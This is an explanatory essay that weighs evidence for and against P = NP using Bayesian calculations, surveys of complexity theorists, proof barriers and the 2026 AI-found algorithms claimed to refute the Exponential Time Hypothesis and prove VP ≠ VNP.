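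Some single existence questions have natural credences. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into strings of 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each input has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Nobody can try every input, but one could build many similar functions with 20-bit inputs and outputs, try all million or so inputs on each, and see what share of the functions ever produce all zeros. A result near 63 per cent would support the estimate for SHA-256, as far as SHA-256 resembles the small functions. P = NP has no small versions to test this way, because a stored table of answers already gives a fast program for formulas up to any fixed size.

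## What evidence bears on whether a fast algorithm exists?

In more than fifty years of searching, nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. This is evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how likely people were to find one if it existed.

### Fifty years of failed search

Let d be the probability that people would have found an existing algorithm by now, and suppose someone starts with a credence of ½ that one exists. The probability that an algorithm exists and everybody missed it is ½ · (1 − d). The probability that none exists is ½, and in that case the search had to fail. After the failure, the credence that an algorithm exists is therefore

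½(1 − d) / [½(1 − d) + ½] = (1 − d) / (2 − d).

From a starting credence of ½, a failed search lowers the credence to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, if d = 0.8, but only to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, if d = 0.2. Lowering it to 3 per cent by failed search alone requires a d of about 0.97. For other starting points, odds are easier to work with, because the failure multiplies the odds that an algorithm exists by 1 − d.

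The value of d depends partly on how hard people have looked for a fast algorithm. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, discusses Uriel Feige's hypothesis about random 3-SAT formulas with so many clauses that almost none has a solution. It holds that no fast program can reject most of these formulas without sometimes wrongly rejecting a nearly satisfiable formula. Nobody knows of such a program, but Barak asks how hard people have tried to find one. Physicists and the organisers of solver competitions mostly study random formulas with few enough clauses to have solutions, so the failure to find such a program is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the size of the field suggests.

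Aaronson thinks that if P = NP, it is puzzling that the whole software industry has found no promising lead in half a century of enormous effort, even toward an algorithm without a proof of correctness. By contrast, programmers had fast practical methods for linear programming, primality testing and network routing decades before anyone fully understood why they worked.

This argument applies only to algorithms that are fast on inputs people have. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 are not fast on such inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type give no speed-up on general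 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no programmer could have found either speed-up by testing. A polynomial-time algorithm could also give no speed-up on inputs of practical size.

It therefore helps to split the credence. Suppose someone divides the initial ½ equally between a practical algorithm, with d = 0.95, and an impractical polynomial-time one, with d = 0.3. After the failed search, the probability of the practical algorithm is about 2 per cent and that of the impractical one is about 25 per cent. The failure is strong evidence against a practical algorithm for 3-SAT, but much weaker evidence against P = NP.

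In one sense, people may already have a fast algorithm. Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side, checks their outputs against the formula, and stops when an output satisfies it. If P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, and Aaronson notes that running the others alongside it slows it by only a polynomial factor. Levin's procedure would then solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, but with a factor so large that nobody could notice it was polynomial. So d must be the probability that people would have recognised a fast algorithm, which is lower than the probability that they would have written one down.

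### Ten searches for the same thing

Researchers have also failed to find fast algorithms for thousands of other NP-complete problems. Suppose ten groups each work on a different one, and each has a 0.2 chance of success if P = NP. If their chances are independent, all ten would fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Seeing all ten fail would then lower a credence of ½ in P = NP to about 0.10.

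Now suppose that, if P = NP, there is a 0.5 chance that the algorithm needs an idea nobody has had yet, and that otherwise each group has a 0.4 chance of finding it. Each group still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the probability that all ten fail is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.50. The credence falls only to about 0.33, and a thousand more failures would not lower it below 1/3.

There is a case for counting the failures separately, because airline schedulers and biologists who study protein folding bring different tools to their problems, and an algorithm that is hard to see in one formulation might be easy to see in another. But Aaronson himself warns amateurs against expecting much from the structure of a particular NP-complete problem. He compares it to hoping that a maths problem will be easier because it is written in German rather than French. If he is right, the failures have a common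 cause and the second calculation is closer to the truth.

Recent events give some support to the second calculation. A reader commenting on Lipton's *A Panel On P vs. NP* (2017) pointed out that many researchers had been trying to improve SAT algorithms without realising it. Counting the edits needed to turn one text of length n into another takes about n² steps. A method that took n^1.99 steps would also give a faster algorithm for satisfiability, which would refute a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Every failure to speed up text comparison therefore looked like another failure to refute the strong hypothesis. If the October 2026 algorithms are correct, the strong hypothesis is false, and those failures were poor evidence for it.

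Failures to find faster algorithms for different problems are closer to independent evidence when the speed-up sought is smaller, because translating one problem into another can cancel a small speed-up. Suppose a translation turns a problem of size n into a formula with N = n² variables. An algorithm that solves the formula in N³ steps solves the original problem in n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. But one that takes 2^√N steps on the formula takes 2ⁿ steps on the original problem, so the speed-up is lost. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because the translation to 3-SAT adds too many variables.

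Translating one problem into another can lose a speed-up even if the translation makes the problem only slightly larger. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the claimed algorithms would speed up problems such as Vertex Cover, which asks for a few points that touch every link of a network. If the chosen points must also be connected to each other, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, and the speed-up disappears. Years of failure to find a faster algorithm for the connected version are therefore separate evidence about its exponential running time, though not about whether P = NP.

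### A better searcher

When a stronger searcher finds fast algorithms that people missed, that suggests people were worse at searching than they thought. Its failure to find one for a problem is new evidence that none exists.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes an example of the first. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. The problem had been open for decades, and many capable people had missed an algorithm that existed all along. The three researchers credited an AI model with the main ideas.

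Suppose several discoveries like this lead someone to lower d for human researchers from 0.8 to 0.5. Their credence that a fast 3-SAT algorithm exists rises from 0.17 to 0.33. If AI systems with a 0.6 chance of finding an algorithm that people missed then search and fail, the odds fall from 1:2 to 1:5 and the credence returns to 0.17. People should therefore be less sure that no fast algorithm exists when a strong searcher has only just started, and more sure once it has looked hard without success.

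AI companies publicise the problems their models solve more than the ones they fail at, so a list of successes exaggerates how much human researchers missed. A failed search for a fast algorithm is evidence only if outsiders know that it took place and would hear of a success, and a company that found a practical way to break most ciphers would have good reasons to keep it secret.

### Two clusters that never meet

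Aaronson's main argument for P ≠ NP, made in his 2014 blog post *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, is that two huge clusters of problems have never been found to overlap. One contains tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and the other contains tens of thousands of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. A few problems, such as factoring, lie in between. If just one problem turned out to belong to both clusters, P would equal NP.

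The best guarantees of known fast algorithms are often close to guarantees that are NP-hard to achieve. Set Cover asks for the fewest sets from a list that together contain all of n items. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the set with the most items still missing, uses at most about ln n times as many sets as necessary, or about seven times as many for 1,000 items. Researchers later proved that a polynomial-time method guaranteeing 0.99 ln n, or any smaller fixed multiple of ln n, would imply P = NP. Proving the same for 1.01 ln n would have shown that P = NP, because the greedy method already achieves that guarantee for large n.

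In 3-SAT, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and a polynomial-time program can always find one that does at least that well. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if a polynomial-time program could guarantee any fixed share above 7/8 on satisfiable formulas, P would equal NP. Scott Aaronson says it is as if an "invisible electric fence" separated the problems known to be in P from those known to be NP-complete. The two groups cannot overlap if P ≠ NP, but if P = NP, nothing prevents an overlap, and near misses like this one are coincidences that need some other explanation.

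Suppose there have been ten independent near misses, each of which had a 30 per cent chance of producing an overlap if P = NP. The chance of no overlap if P = NP is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so finding none would lower a credence of ½ in P = NP to about 3 per cent. Aaronson put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 99 per cent in the post.

But the near misses are probably far from independent. Many of the algorithms on the easy side use a few related methods, including the sum of squares family, which provably fails on random 3-SAT formulas. If the translations between problems are too simple to add any power, algorithms of this type could never have reached the hard side, even if some unfamiliar method shows that P = NP. The absence of an overlap would then be equally likely whether or not P = NP, and the pattern would support only the weaker conclusion that 3-SAT is beyond a broad class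 of known methods. An overlap would also have given a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so part of this evidence was already counted in the failed search for one.

Aaronson's argument also appears to have failed in one case, since OpenAI and Anthropic now claim to have a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. He had inferred from coincidences in running times that 3-SAT with n variables probably needs cⁿ steps for some constant c > 1. In one example, an algorithm for a type of two-player game took about N^(log N) steps on games of size N, and another result translated 3-SAT formulas with n variables into games of size about 2^√n. Together they solve 3-SAT in about 2ⁿ steps (up to a constant factor in the exponent), which is no better than trying every assignment. If the game algorithm had taken only N^(log log N) steps, 3-SAT would have taken about 2^(√n log n). Aaronson wrote that if 3-SAT had a subexponential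 algorithm, it would be hard to explain why such results kept narrowly failing to produce one.

A defender can reply that the fence was only slightly misplaced. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis as false but still find it plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the claimed algorithms are not that fast. The faster game algorithm would have been, so it still counts as a near miss. On this view, Aaronson's mistake was to draw too precise a conclusion from the coincidences, which were consistent with both cⁿ steps and slightly fewer.

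Aaronson lowered his credence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent because of the new algorithms. His odds fell from about 32:1 to 19:1, so he treated the news as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. An update of this size seems reasonable, since the algorithms are evidence against a style of argument but run far slower than polynomial time.

Aaronson also argues for P ≠ NP from theorems that separate classes of problems. P is contained in NP, NP in a class called PSPACE, and PSPACE in another called EXP. Researchers have proved that P ≠ EXP, so at least one of the three containments is strict. If someone initially gives each containment an independent 50% chance of being strict, eight combinations are equally likely, and the theorem rules out one. P ≠ NP holds in four of the remaining seven, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The argument is sound, but it is weak evidence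 by itself.

### Evidence without proof

Experience with one problem can be evidence about another when a reduction links them. For example, a fast algorithm for map colouring would immediately give one for 3-SAT. This makes it hard to defend the view, held by some people, that there can be no evidence of this kind. Aaronson wrote his post partly in reply to one of them, the physicist Luboš Motl, who held that questions in discrete mathematics are so unrelated that experience with some is no guide to others.

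Barak describes a more general way to judge a conjecture without a proof. He asks readers to imagine the simplest world, consistent with current knowledge, in which the conjecture is true, and the simplest in which it is false. If one world has to be much more complicated to fit what people already know, that is a reason to believe in the other. Correct predictions are also evidence for a conjecture. Feige's hypothesis implied that certain problems are hard even to solve approximately, and researchers later reached some of these conclusions without relying on it.

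Barak tried this method on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns systems of simple equations, each linking two variables. According to it, telling systems in which 99 per cent of the equations can hold at once from those in which at most 1 per cent can is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). If the conjecture is true, a single theorem gives the best achievable approximation for a large family of problems, which Barak found beautiful. But he guessed that it was false, because difficult examples were so hard to find. Sum of squares algorithms could handle every example that researchers had built to defeat earlier methods.

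In October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof that it is true, with a version formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that by 30 October the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with Khot, Håstad and others, and was giving talks on how it works. If the proof is right, Barak's guess was wrong. He offered it only as a guess, and one error does not discredit his method, but he relied on a failed search for hard examples, which is the same sort of evidence that people use against P = NP.

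Comparing two worlds is also difficult when one of them is impossible. If P ≠ NP is provable, the world where P = NP contains a contradiction, and that world seems simple only to someone who has not yet derived the contradiction. How contorted each world looks depends on which consequences researchers have chosen to work out, much as the credences of Demski's mathematician depended on which theorems someone chose to announce. Barak's method is therefore most reliable when people have explored both worlds with similar effort. Researchers have come closer to this for P versus NP than for most conjectures, because anyone who designs an algorithm for a hard problem is exploring the world where P = NP.

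### Why a proof is hard to find

Nobody has proved P ≠ NP either, which might count as evidence for P = NP. Three theorems partly explain this failure by showing that certain methods of proof cannot work.

The oldest, relativisation, uses an imaginary black box called an oracle, which answers any question of a certain type in one step. An argument relativises if it still works when every program can consult the same oracle. Diagonal arguments construct a problem that each program on a list gets wrong for at least one input. They usually relativise, because they run the programs without examining how they work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle. P = NP with an oracle so powerful that searching for certificates adds nothing. P ≠ NP with an oracle that hides at most one marked string among the 2ⁿ strings of each length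 n, because checking a marked string takes one question but finding it can take about 2ⁿ. A relativising proof would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so no such proof can settle P versus NP.

Many other attempts at lower bounds look for a property that most functions have but that no function with a small circuit has. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such an argument a natural proof if a fast program can test for the property, given a table of the function's values. The test would distinguish random functions from those that small circuits compute. Cryptographers build ciphers from functions that have small circuits but that they believe look random to every fast program, and the test could be used to break these ciphers. Researchers usually try to prove P ≠ NP by showing that 3-SAT needs large circuits, but if the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show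 this.

Algebrisation extends the first barrier. Around 1990, researchers turned logical formulas into polynomials and used them to find proofs that do not relativise. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the variables can then take values other than 0 and 1. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this technique is not enough to settle P versus NP. Even when some of the programs can also query an oracle in polynomial form, the answer still depends on the oracle.

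Complexity theorists have overcome each barrier separately, but Aaronson writes that few results overcome all three. He expects that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP claimed in November 2026 avoid the natural proofs barrier because they end with a diagonal argument. The barriers therefore rule out particular methods but do not show that a proof is impossible.

They do affect the credence in P = NP indirectly. Let e be the probability that people would have proved P ≠ NP by now if it is true. Since nobody has found an algorithm or a proof that none exists, the odds on P = NP change by a factor of

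(1 − d) / (1 − e).

If d = 0.8 and the starting odds are even, someone who thinks a proof should have been fairly easy (e = 0.5) ends up with a credence of 0.29 in P = NP. If they lower e to 0.1 because of the barriers, their credence falls to 0.18. The lowest it can go is 0.17, when e is zero. Learning why proofs are hard can cancel the apparent evidence for P = NP from the lack of a proof, but it cannot provide positive evidence for P ≠ NP.

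The natural proofs barrier is especially unsuitable as evidence that P ≠ NP, because it assumes that secure ciphers of a certain type exist. That assumption already implies P ≠ NP, so the barrier would not apply if P = NP.

Aaronson adds a simpler reason why it is difficult to prove that a problem is hard. Many problems that resemble NP-complete ones have fast algorithms. Satisfiability, for example, can be solved in linear time if each clause has two literals instead of three. A proof that 3-SAT is hard must not also apply to the two-literal version, and Aaronson says that the flawed proofs he knows of would all have implied that some easy problem is hard. These fast algorithms are also slight evidence for P = NP, since they show how often a clever method has avoided a search that looked unavoidable.

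### Solvers that handle millions of variables

Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, for instance to check whether a chip design can reach a forbidden state. Trying every assignment would take far too long, so the solvers' success can make 3-SAT look easy.

A typical solver guesses the value of one variable and follows the consequences. If all but one literal in a clause is false, the last one must be true, which may force further values in other clauses. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which guesses caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and undoes some of its guesses. In a formula that describes a chip, most values follow from a few others, so one guess can determine thousands of variables and one new clause can exclude a vast number of assignments.

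P = NP requires a polynomial time limit that holds for every formula, including those without such structure. For example, a formula can encode the claim that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes with no two sharing a hole. It has 10,100 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole, and a person can see at once that it has no solution. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that if a refutation of such a formula only combines clauses, as the standard solver does, its length grows exponentially with the number of holes. This does not show that P ≠ NP either, because a program that can count pigeons and holes would refute the formula immediately.

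The formulas that people give to solvers are also a biased sample. Aaronson points out that nobody tries to solve search problems that seem hopeless, even though some would be feasible if P = NP with a practical algorithm. Examples include finding a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with at most a billion lines. In both cases, a program can check a proposed answer.

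Solvers would probably do well on chip designs whether or not P = NP, so their success should barely change the credence that P = NP. In the post about the panel, Lipton's co-author Kenneth Regan speculates that NP-complete problems may "masquerade" as easy ones, which would also explain the solvers' success even if P ≠ NP. Lipton believes that P = NP, and was the only panelist who did.

Formulas that encode ciphers are more informative. A formula that asks for the key of a standard modern cipher can be much smaller than many industrial formulas, yet no publicly known solver can find the key. This is evidence against a practical algorithm for 3-SAT, but it is part of the fifty years of failed search, so if d already includes it, adding it again would count it twice.

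## How confident were the experts, and how often were they right?

### Three polls of the field

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his field three times on whether P = NP. He published the results in 2002, 2012 and 2019, each about a year after collecting the answers. The third appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Axioms cannot settle it | Don't know or don't care |
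|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The share choosing P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 88 per cent in 2019, but this is weak evidence of growing confidence because almost all of the rise came from the disappearance of "don't know" answers. Among those who picked a side, 87 per cent chose P ≠ NP in 2002, 91 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019.

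The survey tool probably explains part of the change. For the first two polls, people emailed answers in their own words. For the third, in 2019, Gasarch used SurveyMonkey, which offered set answers and a box for comments. He suspects that people felt obliged to tick one of the answers, although he also thinks the field has matured. Response counts for other questions support his suspicion, since some had fewer than 20 responses in the earlier polls, while every question had at least 80 in 2019.

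The percentages show how many respondents chose each answer, not how confident they were. If every respondent had a credence of 0.6 in P ≠ NP, all of them would choose it and the poll would show 100 per cent, just as it would if every credence were 0.99. The respondents were also not a random sample, since Gasarch wrote to theorists and, in 2011, also appealed to blog readers. In the 2019 poll, 99 per cent of the respondents he counted as having thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP.

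Gasarch also asked when someone would settle the question. In 2019, 66 per cent expected an answer before 2100, up from 53 per cent in 2012, even though he could think of little or no progress between the two polls. One respondent, Ryan Krusinga, expected AI to bring the answer sooner than people thought. Another, Oliver Friedman, predicted that a neural network would find a proof that people could check step by step without having any feeling for its truth. All three polls predate the AI results of 2026, so they do not show what the field believes now.

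### A knock on the door at 3 a.m.

The 2019 poll asked people who believed that P ≠ NP which answer they would expect if three wise colleagues told them that someone had settled P versus NP, but not which way. Of 89 people, 72 still expected P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, and said he would have switched himself.

His reason is that a proof of P = NP could be a single clever trick that someone finds tomorrow, while a proof of P ≠ NP seemed very far off. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.97 in P ≠ NP. They think that if P ≠ NP, the chance of a proof appearing this year is 0.1 per cent, and that if P = NP, the chance of someone finding the algorithm this year is 3 per cent. After the knock on the door, they should compare

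0.97 × 0.001 = 0.00097 with 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

Their credence in P ≠ NP falls to about 52 per cent. Someone who would stay close to 97 per cent must think the two kinds of proof are about equally likely to appear, or must be inferring something from who has the proof. Several respondents did the latter. The colleagues named in the question were complexity theorists who believe that P ≠ NP, and Lance Fortnow, also a complexity theorist, answered that such people would have proved P ≠ NP. He added that his answer might be different for three designers of algorithms.

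### Someone who wrote down numbers

In a 2019 essay, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, Ryan Williams of MIT estimated the probability that P ≠ NP at 80 per cent, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true at 70 per cent, and that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true at 25 per cent.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. The strong form is about k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k literals. It holds that for every δ < 1 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^(δn) steps. Known methods take about 2^(n − n/k) steps, which is 2^(0.67n) for k = 3 but 2^(0.99n) for k = 100, so the saving over trying every assignment shrinks as clauses get longer. If the strong form is true, this is unavoidable.

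The strong form of ETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, so coherent credences must be at least as high for ETH as for its strong form, and at least as high for P ≠ NP as for ETH. Williams's credences of 25, 70 and 80 per cent meet this condition. Giving P = NP a 12 per cent chance and the failure of ETH only 5 per cent would violate it, because ETH fails if P = NP.

In his lecture slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams said that he believed the hypothesis was false and that most of his colleagues disagreed. He joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime. He also argued that his belief had been useful to him whether or not it was true. In 2010 he tried to solve satisfiability faster by turning formulas into polynomials and evaluating them at many points at once. His method was worse than existing ones for ordinary formulas, but it worked for a wider class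 of circuits called ACC⁰. The next day he showed that this speed-up implies what became one of the field's best-known lower bounds, which is that NEXP, a very large class of problems, contains some that no small ACC⁰ circuits can solve.

### Do past surprises call for caution?

Williams, Lipton and the computer scientist Emanuele Viola all point to the history of their field as a reason for doubt. Viola, who has said he believes that P = NP, likes to cite Andrey Kolmogorov, who conjectured in the 1950s that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n² steps, roughly what the method taught in school takes. Kolmogorov reasoned that people had used such methods for thousands of years and would surely have found a better one if it existed. In 1960 a student named Anatoly Karatsuba heard the conjecture at Kolmogorov's seminar and within about a week found a method that takes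 n^1.58 steps.

In Gasarch's poll, Fortnow compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive. He replies that the sceptics have selected their cases. People retell the surprises because they make better stories than conjectures that turn out as everybody expected.

One can test the experts' expectations on ten well-known questions about what limited computation can do. Each had a commonly expected answer before anyone claimed to have settled it.

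| Question | Expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can one multiply n-digit numbers in far fewer than n² steps? | No | Yes, 1960 |
| Can small, shallow circuits tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s? | No | No, 1981 |
| Can a program with only five memory states find the majority of n bits in polynomially many steps? | No | Yes, 1986 |
| If very little memory is enough to check that a route exists, is it enough to check that none does? | No | Yes, 1987 |
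| Can a powerful prover convince a fast checker, through questions and answers, that a formula has no solution? | No | Yes, 1989 |
| Is there a polynomial-time test for primes? | Yes | Yes, 2002 |
| Can small ACC⁰ circuits solve every problem in NEXP? | No | No, 2010 |
| Is there a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT? | No | Yes, claimed October 2026 |
| Can quantum computers give exponential speed-ups on problems without structure? | No | No, claimed November 2026 |
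| Can small arithmetic circuits compute the permanent of a matrix? | No | No, claimed November 2026 |

The usual expectation was right in five of the ten cases. The date for the prime test comes from MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021). The quantum result comes from Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), which reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on 6 November that had not yet passed peer review. The list omits the exponent of matrix multiplication because, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI's claim about it conflicts with one by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, who puts it at 2.

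Fortnow's point applies to this list too. The experts were wrong every time if we count only the four old surprises, but right five times out of six if we leave those out. A list drawn up before the answers were known would be fairer. In 2001 the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger was writing a survey with numbered open problems, and Williams set out to solve them. Problem 4.4 was to find a faster exact algorithm for Max-Cut, the task of splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the split, and Williams found one in 2003. Problem 7.4 was to find evidence for the strong hypothesis, assuming ETH. If the 2026 disproof is correct, ETH is false. These two problems weren't chosen because of how they turned out, but two are too few for a success rate.

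The choice of stories biases the table, but a more important bias comes from which conjectures get settled. In all five cases where the experts were wrong, they had expected that something could not be done. Such claims are much easier to refute than to prove, so the false ones tend to be settled sooner than the true ones. Suppose experts hold 1,000 conjectures of this kind, of which 900 are true, and after some decades they have proved 45 of the 900 true ones and refuted 50 of the 100 false ones. More than half of the settled conjectures would be false, even though the experts were right about 90 per cent of the 1,000.

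Five surprises in ten do not justify a credence of one half in P = NP, but they do count against near-certainty that P ≠ NP. If experts were right about impossibility 99 per cent of the time, only ten in every thousand of their impossibility conjectures would be false, and a run of well-known refutations would be much harder to explain.

### A claimed disproof of ETH

OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* on 26 October 2026. According to Enter.co, an internal model found the proof on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it with Lean the next day. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate disproof hours after OpenAI's announcement, with its AI model Claude as the named author. Anthropic says an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm without human input, also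 on 16 October.

Both algorithms do more than ETH's failure requires, because they count a formula's solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists. They work for any fixed clause length, and Brunner and colleagues give the running time for both as

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. If that factor were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent would be n for a formula with 2¹⁶ variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. The exponent would be n/2 for 2²⁵⁶ variables and n/16 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It therefore becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, though extremely slowly. Under ETH, this fraction can never fall below some fixed ε, so any algorithm with this running time would refute both ETH and its strong form.

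OpenAI's algorithm makes no random choices and uses only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) classes it as an interpolation algorithm. Interpolation means working out a polynomial from some of its values. For example, the quadratic that takes the values 1, 3 and 7 at 0, 1 and 2 is x² + x + 1, so its value at 3 is 13.

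Anthropic's algorithm turns counting into a problem called the clique sum. The problem has K nodes, and each pair is joined by an edge that carries a few bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every pattern of bits on its edges. Filling in all the bits picks one number from each table, and the clique sum is the product of these numbers, added up over every way of filling in the bits.

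An example with three nodes, A, B and C, shows how this counts solutions. The edge AB carries the bit x, AC carries y and BC carries z. A's table contains a 1 when "x or y" is true and a 0 otherwise. B's table does the same for "not-x or z", and C's for "not-y or not-z". The product of the three entries is 1 exactly when all three clauses are true, so its sum over all values of x, y and z is the number of solutions. There are two solutions here, one where only y is true and one where only x and z are true.

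Adding up the products one at a time is no faster than trying every assignment. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* describes the recursion that produces the saving. Each level squares the number of nodes K, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent per edge bit by a constant. If the constant were √2, the total saving would always be √(log K), and a square root of this kind appears in the running time. The same recursion can count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j, which refutes another published conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis.

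### What the checks cover

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean checked a slightly weaker running time than the one in OpenAI's paper, but one still fast enough to refute ETH. A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider said he expected the proof to hold up, but pointed out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Anthropic's paper also comes with Lean files, according to Tamindir.

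Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising their review with Williams. They asked OpenAI for all the raw data, and it agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. However, OpenAI's advisory panel on mathematics advised AI companies not to choose particular people to see results first, because this gives unequal access and lets a company benefit from the reviewers' reputations.

The three reviewers reacted differently to the news. In an AFP interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated because he had long doubted the hypothesis in public. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain how they had thought of it. Paturi was surprised, but said that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear.

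Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false but list no completed report from the review that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams announced. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) is more careful and refers to "reported" algorithms. The disproof is very likely correct, since two companies produced separate arguments and a program checked the steps, but the review was still unfinished.

Paturi seems to have been right about the research. Hundreds of papers show that some problem has no fast algorithm if ETH is true. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove it equivalent to the bound they still find plausible, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0.

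Most of the old conclusions then still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, a 3-SAT formula of size s can be translated into a flat map of about N = s² places that has a round trip visiting every place once exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that found such trips in 2^(N^0.49) steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. ETH gives only a slightly stronger bound, ruling out anything noticeably faster than 2^(√N).

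Other results weaken more. One concerns a k × k grid of points, some of them linked, where the task is to choose one point from each row so that all k are linked to each other. ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k log k, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out one that takes about 2ᵏ steps. A version of the strong hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length remains open, because the new algorithms work only when clause length is fixed.

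The experts who trusted ETH were therefore wrong about a precise claim but may still be right about a vaguer one, that 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time. Confident beliefs often fail this way, and a yes-or-no score counts such a failure as a complete miss.

### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

Four weeks later, on 23 November, both companies published claimed proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979 and that nearly all experts expected to be true. Under the conjecture, the class VNP is larger than VP, the families of polynomials that can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications.

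The standard example is a pair of formulas that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables give longer sums, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13 × 13 table gives more than six billion terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn most of the table into zeros and multiply the numbers left on the diagonal. The same step changes the permanent, and nobody has found a shortcut for computing it.

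Anthropic's paper claims that no efficient algorithm for the permanent exists, because the number of operations needed for an m × m table grows faster than any fixed power of m. It also argues that circuits that only approximate the permanent are no better. The paper runs to about 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. The permanent is still easy to compute in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, such as arithmetic with single bits, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant. The paper therefore gives a similar result for another polynomial, which adds up the round trips through a network, and claims that this one is hard in every number system.

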